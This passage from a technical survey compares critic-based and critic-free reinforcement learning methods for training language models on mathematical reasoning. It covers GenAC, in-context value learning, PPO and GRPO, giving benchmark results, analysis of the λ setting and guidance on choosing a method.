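where $\hat v$ is its prediction and $R$ is the rollout's outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the prediction equals the true chance of success. Finally, the critic and the policy train together.

The table gives the squared error on partial solutions at each stage, with and without the description of the policy:

| Critic | Without description | With description |
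|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no training on this task | 0.164 | 0.129 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained | 0.308 | 0.299 |
| After imitating GPT-5 | 0.164 | 0.137 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.058 | 0.051 |

GPT-5 does poorly because it lacks information about how often this much weaker policy will succeed. A description of the policy's size and average success rate helps a little, but it doesn't show which kinds of algebra the policy gets wrong or how often it detects its own mistakes. The trained critic learned these patterns from the policy's results, so the description helps it less.

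Written reasoning seems to help by itself. The ordinary critic's error in a comparable test was 0.067. GenAC's was 0.058 without the description, and 0.056 with the description but without the imitation stage. So neither the description nor the imitation stage accounts for the whole improvement, though Shan and colleagues didn't remove both at once.

GenAC's critic had a larger lead over the ordinary critic on datasets that neither had trained on. Its squared error on the 2024 AIME was 0.025, compared with 0.052 for the ordinary critic. On graduate-level science questions, the errors were 0.030 and 0.058, respectively.

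GenAC's critic was also better at picking the best of several next segments. Shan and colleagues took the segment with the highest success rate in 32 continuations as the right choice:

| Candidates | Guessing | Ordinary critic | GenAC's critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Near-ties between candidates lower the highest possible score, so the figures may understate how good GenAC's critic is. The critic still chose the wrong segment two times out of three when it had eight to choose from.

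In one example, the problem is to find where two curves have parallel tangents. The critic assigned a value of 0.6 after a sound beginning and 0.1 after the policy dismissed a valid solution, and the critic's text identified the mistake. The ordinary critic's predictions were misleading at the same points.

The critic's scores come in steps of 0.1, which is too coarse to show the small changes in value that most segments cause. The critic also samples each score separately, so two neighbouring scores can differ by chance even when the value hasn't changed.

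### What the written reasoning buys in training

GenAC improves the policy less than it improves the critic. After 200 training steps, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.90% for GenAC, 50.22% for GRPO and 50.39% for VC-PPO, which uses a pretrained ordinary critic.

Shan and colleagues repeated the two baselines with other random seeds but ran GenAC only once. VC-PPO's three runs averaged 50.85%, and the best reached 51.23%. GenAC beat that run by 0.67 points, which is less than the 0.84-point gap between VC-PPO's best and worst runs. The lead comes mostly from the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC, another high-school competition. On three of the other four benchmarks, GenAC scored slightly below VC-PPO's average. Its lead did grow in the second half of training, which would make sense if its critic adapted better to a changing policy.

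These runs used λ = 1, like the main TPPO runs. A critic that can detect a wrong step might help more with a lower λ.

The critic generates about 5,100 tokens of reasoning for an average response of 2,048 tokens. By Shan and colleagues' count, a training step takes 2.1 times as many arithmetic operations as with PPO and 3.8 times as many as with GRPO. The whole run, including the critic's pretraining, takes 2.5 times as many as with PPO. Sampling four continuations from every segment, as in VinePPO, would take 4.3 times as many per step as PPO.

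The actual time needed may be higher, because the count assumes that the critic processes each rollout once and reuses the work for all its segments. It also assumes that writing a token takes no longer than reading one, though writing is usually slower because tokens are generated one after another. Scoring fewer segments, or training the critic on only some of its own texts, would save time.

### In-context value learning: reading other attempts

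A critic can also learn about the policy from other rollouts of the same problem. Manvi and colleagues propose in-context value learning (ICVL), which gives the critic these rollouts, each with its reward, followed by the prefix to be judged. The critic is a language model that outputs the probability of success.

This design combines value prediction with whole-rollout comparison. At the start of a rollout, the critic can average the rewards of the other attempts, as RLOO does. Later, it can use the outcomes of the attempts that took a similar route. In Case B, it could detect that most attempts with the minus sign succeeded and most without it failed, and so identify the decisive difference without deriving the algebra. Hista also pools similar prefixes, but it uses a fixed distance measure, whereas the ICVL critic learns which similarities matter.

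Other rollouts help the critic because in practice it is uncertain about both the correct answer and how the policy tends to behave. They would not help a critic with a perfect model of the policy, since they don't affect how the current rollout continues. Manvi and colleagues compared two kinds of extra input to the critic, 32 rollouts or the correct answer. The rollouts gave the lower training loss, and the difference remained after training had levelled off.

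Adding rollouts to the input kept lowering the loss, but with diminishing returns. On competition problems, the loss was proportional to $k^{-0.16}$, where $k$ is the number of rollouts, so each doubling lowered it by about 10%.

### What the critic must not read

The critic may read the other rollouts to the end, but not the one it is judging, because a baseline mustn't depend on the token under evaluation. For extra information $I$, the condition is

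$$\mathbb{E}\left[V_\phi(s_t, I)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right] = 0,$$

and it holds if $I$ is independent of the next token $a_t$, given the prefix $s_t$.

Giving the critic access to even the next token can remove that token's credit. Suppose the critic in Case B has access to token 300 when it computes the baseline for that token. It predicts 0.9 for rollouts that keep the sign and 0.1 for those that lose it. The average weight is then 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 on a kept sign and 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 on a lost sign, so the decisive token gets no credit on average.

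A critic that reads the whole ending and its reward can predict $R$ exactly. The advantage $R - V$ is then zero everywhere, and the policy learns nothing. Manvi and colleagues trained such a critic as a check. Its training loss reached zero, and its predictions did not correlate with those of the ICVL critic.

The correct answer is safe to include because the prompt already determines it, and other rollouts are safe because the policy samples them separately. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) states the same rule and points out that RLOO's baseline is a critic of this kind. That baseline needs no training and uses only the other rollouts' rewards. Comments on the finished rollout, or error messages from running its code, would break the rule.

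The rule guarantees an unbiased update only at λ = 1. At lower settings, the critic's predictions have to be accurate as well.

### ICVL's accuracy and the reversal at λ = 0

Manvi and colleagues trained the critic from Qwen3-1.7B, the same model that served as the policy. They then compared its predictions with Monte Carlo values at nine points in each of 16 rollouts. The average squared errors were:

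| Part of the rollout | Ordinary critic | ICVL |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Late | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The errors fell by more than half in every part. But each part covers only about 48 prefixes from the same 16 rollouts, and each reference value comes from only eight continuations, which can add as much as 0.03 to the squared error. The ordinary critic was also very bad in the middle part, since always predicting 0.5 can't give a squared error above 0.25.

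In examples that Manvi and colleagues selected, the value changed at recognisable events. It dropped when the policy wrote that cos β − sin β equals 1/2 instead of 0. In another attempt, it rose after the policy withdrew a wrong answer and wrote the right one.

The strongest evidence comes from training the policy. All methods started at 9.48% on the 2025 AIME and trained on 1,024 new rollouts:

| Method | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0 |
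|---|---|---|
| PPO with an ordinary critic | 17.29% | 11.46% |
| PPO with ICVL | 16.56% | 29.27% |

Setting λ to 0 removed almost all the benefit of training with the ordinary critic but gave by far the best result with ICVL. GRPO reached 18.96%, and a policy that imitated a copy of itself that was given the solution reached 19.98%. The same reversal occurred on three other mathematics benchmarks. On MATH-500, lowering λ from 0.99 to 0 reduced accuracy from 78.90% to 71.50% with the ordinary critic but raised it from 79.75% to 84.65% with ICVL.

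Manvi and colleagues say that a better critic can contribute little at λ = 0.99 because that setting relies mainly on final rewards. This doesn't fit long responses, because at λ = 0.99 the final reward's weight has already fallen to 5% at 300 tokens from the end. In a response of several thousand tokens, most tokens get their credit from the critic at either setting. But λ = 0.99 also credits a token with changes in the critic's estimates over roughly the next hundred tokens, which could make a precise signal less precise. A run at λ = 1 would help separate these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

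The reversal is still hard to explain unless the ICVL critic follows changes in value. Both critics learned from the same earlier rollouts and guided the same policy with the same algorithm, so at λ = 0 only the quality of their predictions could have caused the difference.

### How far the ICVL result carries over

The 29.27% comes from a narrow experiment, which covers one model with 1.7 billion parameters, only mathematics, and a single round of adaptation. The program calculated the critic's predictions once, for one rollout from each of 1,024 problems that the policy solved only some of the time, and PPO then trained on these stored values. The critic therefore never had to keep up with a changing policy, which is a large part of what makes an ordinary critic's task difficult.

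The 1,024 rollouts are also a small part of the data behind the result. To train the critic, Manvi and colleagues first generated 32 rollouts for each problem in three datasets. One dataset, DeepScaleR, has about 40,000 problems, so the critic's training set probably contained more than a million rollouts with verified rewards. GRPO used none of these, so the comparison is uneven. The data alone don't explain the gain, because imitating all the successful rollouts brought the policy only to 13.02%. But ICVL saves rollouts overall only if one critic can be reused for many rounds of training.

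Memory is another constraint, because the critic reads up to 32 attempts at once and each may be thousands of tokens long. Venkatraman and colleagues also warn that too much text can make a real critic less accurate, even though extra information can't, in theory, make a perfect predictor worse.

Their own experiments test the idea with a 4-billion-parameter policy in continuous training, where the policy and the critic change together. In one task, the policy predicts a program's output or finds an input that gives a required output. For each rollout, the critic also received the other three in its group of four, with their rewards. This critic did better than both an ordinary critic and the group average as a baseline, and its lead grew during training. The ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average.

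The largest gain came in Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell per turn and the critic had access to the solved grid. With that grid, the critic can judge a half-filled one without solving most of the puzzle itself, much as a reference answer helps it judge a partial solution in mathematics.

These results average two or three runs per method and measure reward during training, not accuracy on new problems. Because λ was 1, they also don't test whether such a critic can be trusted to assign credit alone, as ICVL's critic did at λ = 0.

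Venkatraman and colleagues also propose a safeguard for times when the critic is inaccurate. Their method TETHER uses the baseline

$$b_t = (1-\rho)\,\bar R_{\text{others}} + \rho\,V_\phi(s_t),$$

where $\bar R_{\text{others}}$ is the average reward of the other rollouts in the group. It sets ρ to whatever value best predicts the final rewards. A poor critic gets a ρ near 0, which leaves RLOO's baseline, and an accurate one gets a ρ near 1.

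## What direct comparisons show and what laboratories use

Papers that propose a new method usually also train the same model with ordinary PPO and with GRPO as baselines. Their results are a useful source of direct comparisons, because the researchers seldom have much reason to favour one baseline over the other. Only scores in the same row of this table are comparable, since the models, training problems and token limits differ between studies:

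| Study | Model and test | Before training | PPO | GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | 7B, grade-school problems | 69.6% | 78.9% | 74.8% | 75.3% |
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | 7B, MATH | 32.8% | 42.8% | 36.4% | 36.8% |
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | 1.1B, MATH | 15.5% | 18.1% | 17.8% | 17.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, SPPO | 1.5B, five mathematics benchmarks | 44.96% | 44.06% | 47.08% | 46.15% |
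| Wang and colleagues, SPPO | 7B, five mathematics benchmarks | 52.49% | 56.44% | 57.44% | 57.02% |
| Wang and colleagues, TPPO | 4B, seven mathematics benchmarks | 18.0% | 34.6% | 35.4% | – |
| Wang and colleagues, TPPO | 8B, seven mathematics benchmarks | 23.1% | 37.5% | 38.5% | – |
| Manvi and colleagues | 1.7B, 2025 AIME | 9.48% | 17.29% | 18.96% | – |

PPO clearly outperforms GRPO only in the runs by Kazemnejad and colleagues. There, PPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH score by 10.0 points, while GRPO raised it by 3.6. In the other three studies, GRPO leads by 0.8 to 3.0 points.

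A one-point lead means little, because the average score over six benchmarks varied by 0.84 points between random seeds when Shan and colleagues repeated PPO with a pretrained critic. In the TPPO study, GRPO's lead depends heavily on one benchmark, Minerva. Without it, PPO is 0.1 points ahead with the 4-billion-parameter model, and GRPO is about a quarter of a point ahead with the larger one. On three tests outside mathematics, GRPO leads by 2.8 points with the smaller model, and PPO leads by 2.4 points with the larger.

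Neither method is consistently better on other tasks either. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) compares the two on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After 250 training steps with a 3-billion-parameter model, PPO's reward was 0.567 and GRPO's was 0.575. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a project called Logic-RL, in which PPO did much better than GRPO on logic puzzles, but warns that this result may not carry over to mathematics and programming.

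### PPO's lead on short solutions

Kazemnejad and colleagues limited solutions to about 1,000 tokens, while the models in the SPPO and TPPO studies could write thousands. PPO may do better on short text because the critic has less to predict and the final reward has to be passed back through fewer tokens. But none of these studies varied only the length, so its effect can't be separated from that of the studies' other differences.

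PPO's lead is surprising because its critic picked the best of five next steps hardly more often than chance. But a critic can reduce noise even if it can't rank next steps, by no longer crediting tokens once the outcome is nearly certain. This critic probably helped in that way, since many of its predictions were close to the sampled values.

Tuning may also have favoured PPO. Kazemnejad and colleagues searched extensively for good PPO settings, including λ, the batch size and the number of passes over each batch. They started GRPO and RLOO from those settings, then did some further tuning to stabilise them. DPO+, which trains on pairs of right and wrong answers without reinforcement learning, beat GRPO in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. GRPO might have done better with its own search.

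### λ and the critic's starting point

DeepSeek's researchers compared PPO and GRPO on MATH in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They used a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for each token. At λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source PPO software, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. At λ = 1, it did nearly as well.

The near-tie is credible partly because DeepSeek invented GRPO and had no obvious reason to favor PPO. A near-tie would also be expected if the critic mostly learned how difficult each problem is, because PPO at λ = 1 then works much like GRPO. A comparison that leaves PPO at its default λ may therefore measure the effect of that setting more than the value of having a critic.

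The experiment by Manvi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. With an ordinary critic, lowering λ from 0.99 to 0 reduced PPO's score on the 2025 AIME by 5.8 points, more than three times the gap between PPO and GRPO. PPO also used λ = 1 in Logic-RL, where it performed best.

PPO can beat GRPO even with a low λ. In the ByteDance experiments by Yuan and colleagues, it did so with λ = 0.95 for the policy and a pretrained critic, so how the critic is initialized also matters.

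*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports unstable PPO training at λ = 1. In a run on four olympiad problems, the returns (the total rewards from each token onwards) grew exponentially from about step 100. Runs with a lower λ remained stable, but they used eight MATH problems instead, so λ may not be the cause. If the only reward is a bounded score for the final answer, the returns at λ = 1 can't grow beyond that bound. This growth therefore suggests another term in the reward, such as a penalty for drifting from the original model, or a fault in the software.

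### What the studies held equal

Kazemnejad and colleagues gave PPO and the group methods the same number of training rollouts per problem. In the SPPO study, the methods used the same number of problems per batch, but PPO sampled one rollout per problem and GRPO sampled eight. A training step for the smaller model therefore used 256 rollouts with PPO and 2,048 with GRPO. Averaging each update over eight times as many rollouts may account for some of GRPO's three-point lead.

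PPO's batch size may also help explain why its scores fell below those of the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model. When Li and colleagues took one gradient step per batch, only the runs with smaller batches failed. In the SPPO study, PPO improved the 7-billion-parameter model by four points with a batch twice as large, but that run also used different training problems.

The TPPO study compares the methods more evenly, with eight rollouts per problem for both, and the gap is only about a point. PPO gained almost nothing from the extra rollouts. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 37.5% with eight rollouts per problem and 37.4% with one.

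For the same number of rollouts, however, PPO uses more compute than GRPO because it also has to run and train the critic. The operation counts by Shan and colleagues imply that a PPO step takes about 1.8 times as much arithmetic as a GRPO step. The difference in time is probably smaller, since both methods have to generate the rollouts, which is slow. A developer with a fixed number of GPU-hours might still get more rollouts from GRPO, while one whose rollouts involve slow tools or expensive experiments may care more about learning from each attempt.

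### VAPO and SPPO in another team's experiments

Wang and colleagues also trained VAPO and SPPO as baselines for TPPO. Both did less well than in the papers that introduced them:

| Method, eight rollouts per problem | 4B policy | 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.6% | 37.5% |
| GRPO | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| VAPO | 32.0% | 37.6% |
| SPPO | 35.6% | 38.0% |

In ByteDance's own experiments, VAPO scored 55 points higher than ordinary PPO on the 2024 AIME. In this comparison, it scored 2.6 points lower than PPO with the smaller model and about the same with the larger one.

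The baseline explains much of the change. ByteDance's ordinary PPO collapsed because of a badly initialised critic and a λ of 0.95, both of which VAPO corrects. The PPO runs in the TPPO study used λ = 1 and didn't collapse, so VAPO had less to correct. Its length-dependent λ may even have hurt performance, because it relies heavily on the critic, and the ordinary critic in this setup tracked changes in value poorly. The original VAPO experiments also used a much larger policy and critic, at 32 billion parameters, and a larger critic may be more reliable.

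SPPO originally led PPO by 4.0 points with the smaller model and 1.7 with the larger. Part of that lead came from a PPO run that had gone wrong. In the TPPO study, the leads were 1.0 and 0.5 points. With one rollout per problem, its intended setting, SPPO scored 0.1 points below PPO on Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.4 points above it on Qwen3-4B. SPPO's main advantage was speed, which these accuracy scores don't measure.

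The replications also have a weakness, because Wang and colleagues were comparing VAPO and SPPO with a method they were proposing, and researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own method than its rivals.

### Why DeepSeek chose GRPO

DeepSeek first used GRPO in 2024 for its mathematics model and kept it for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two practical reasons for choosing GRPO over PPO: a value network takes extra memory and computation, and PPO needs additional runs to find a good λ. These reasons are strong if careful tuning only makes PPO perform as well as GRPO.

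The paper also argues that long reasoning makes values harder to predict. The model may later revise or contradict what it wrote, so a partial response is less informative about the final answer. This does make the network's task harder, but the value is just as meaningful, because it already accounts for the chance that the policy will correct its mistakes. A critic therefore has to judge both whether the text contains a mistake and how likely the policy is to recover from it.

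DeepSeek also objects to how PPO handles the KL penalty for drifting from the original model. PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, so a long response accumulates more of it. With an average penalty of 0.0001 per token, a 10,000-token response would lose a full point, as much as a correct answer earns. GRPO puts the penalty directly in the loss instead. This objection is a reason to change how PPO handles the penalty, but not to remove the critic. The SPPO experiments, for example, trained PPO with no KL penalty.

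### Would a good critic discourage exploration?

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, trained Kimi k1.5 without a value network, arguing that even an accurate one could hinder learning. An accurate value network would penalise a mistaken step, even one from which the model might recover. But attempts that go wrong and recover may teach the model to find and fix its errors, and a reward for the final answer reinforces the whole attempt, including the mistake.

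Training without a critic still discourages mistaken steps, at least on average. Suppose the correct step leads to success 90% of the time and the mistaken one 60% of the time, and the policy picks each equally often. The value before the choice is 0.75, so the mistaken step has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15. With whole-rollout rewards and the same baseline, 60% of the attempts that take the mistaken step get +0.25 and the other 40% get −0.75, which also averages −0.15.

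Accurate values would also reward the recovery directly. If a step identifies the error and raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.95, its advantage is +0.35. Trying an uncertain approach may raise the chance of success, and so earn positive credit, if the model has no better option.

Moonshot's concern could still apply to exploration over a whole training run. The value measures the current policy's expected reward, so it gives no credit for practice that would make later policies better at recovering from errors. Whole-rollout rewards sometimes reinforce a detour by chance, and that noise might preserve the behaviour long enough for the model to improve at it. Testing this would require accurate values on long solutions, perhaps from sampled continuations, and a comparison of how often models trained with each method recover from their own errors.

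### ByteDance's case for a value network

ByteDance's paper *VAPO* argues that methods with a critic can ultimately perform better than methods without one, provided that the critic can be trained well. In hard problems, one subtle error can ruin a solution, and a critic could trace the failure to that error. Its predictions could also be less noisy than final rewards. A critic learns from every problem it trains on and can apply what it has learned to new attempts, whereas a group average uses only the attempts at one problem.

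SPPO's results support the last argument. The evidence for finer credit assignment is weaker, because ordinary critics have performed poorly in direct tests and the in-context critic from Manvi and colleagues has so far succeeded only in a narrow experiment.

VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO on the 2024 AIME doesn't isolate the effect of its value network. Both methods started from the same 32-billion-parameter model, but DAPO's 50% was a previously reported score. VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct responses, which DAPO doesn't do. Without that extra loss, VAPO scored 54%, a lead of four points. The parts of the recipe interact, so one can't simply credit those four points to the value network.

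### What developers have disclosed

Li and colleagues describe training without a value network as the prevailing approach, citing 2025 technical reports on systems from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba's Qwen team and MiniMax. Those developers may have changed their methods since, and the reports don't show how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their strongest models.

Smaller reasoning projects have used both whole-rollout comparison and value networks. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, Light-R1 used GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter model, and Xiaomi used a modified GRPO for its 7-billion-parameter MiMo. Open-Reasoner-Zero used ordinary PPO with λ = 1 and no discounting, and reported stable training without VAPO's elaborate fixes. This shows that long reasoning doesn't always make PPO unworkable, but it doesn't establish that the critic gave useful credit to individual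 steps.

GRPO's popularity is weak evidence that it assigns credit better, because a developer can reasonably accept noisier credit assignment to simplify the software and save the memory that a second large network would occupy.

### Choosing a method

Before changing the algorithm, a developer should check the following:

1. Measure how often the policy solves each training problem. If most groups are all right or all wrong, choosing different problems will usually help more than a better baseline.
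2. Check the PPO recipe. Pretrain the critic, use λ = 1 for its targets, and try one gradient step on a large batch. Compare several values of λ for the policy.
3. Test the critic on several attempts at the same problem, with sampled continuations as the reference. If it does no better than the group average, there is little reason to pay for it or to lower the policy's λ.
4. Compare methods with the same number of rollouts and again with the same computing time, using more than one random seed. Give each method a similar amount of tuning.

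Comparing a group of rollouts for each problem is a sensible default when the verifier takes little compute, memory is limited, and the policy solves many of the problems some of the time. Eight rollouts per problem give a fairly good baseline. All the rollouts of a problem should stay in the same gradient step so that the parts of their gradients unrelated to reward can cancel.

**Branching** suits short solutions, or longer ones with a few places worth testing. Generating $K$ continuations from each of $M$ evenly spaced points adds about as much text as $KM/2$ full rollouts. Four continuations from each of three points therefore add about six rollouts' worth of text, which is practical, but testing every step of a long solution would add too much. Four continuations per point reliably detect only large changes. Outside text-only tasks, branching also requires a way to restore the agent's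 environment to the branching point.

A value network is more attractive when each rollout is slow or resource-intensive and the developer can't run several attempts per problem. It is also more likely to work well when it can use a reference answer or earlier attempts, or when one pretrained critic can serve many training runs. If the critic can estimate a problem's difficulty but can't evaluate the steps of a solution, a prompt-only critic like SPPO's is safer, because it provides a baseline without estimating which steps mattered.
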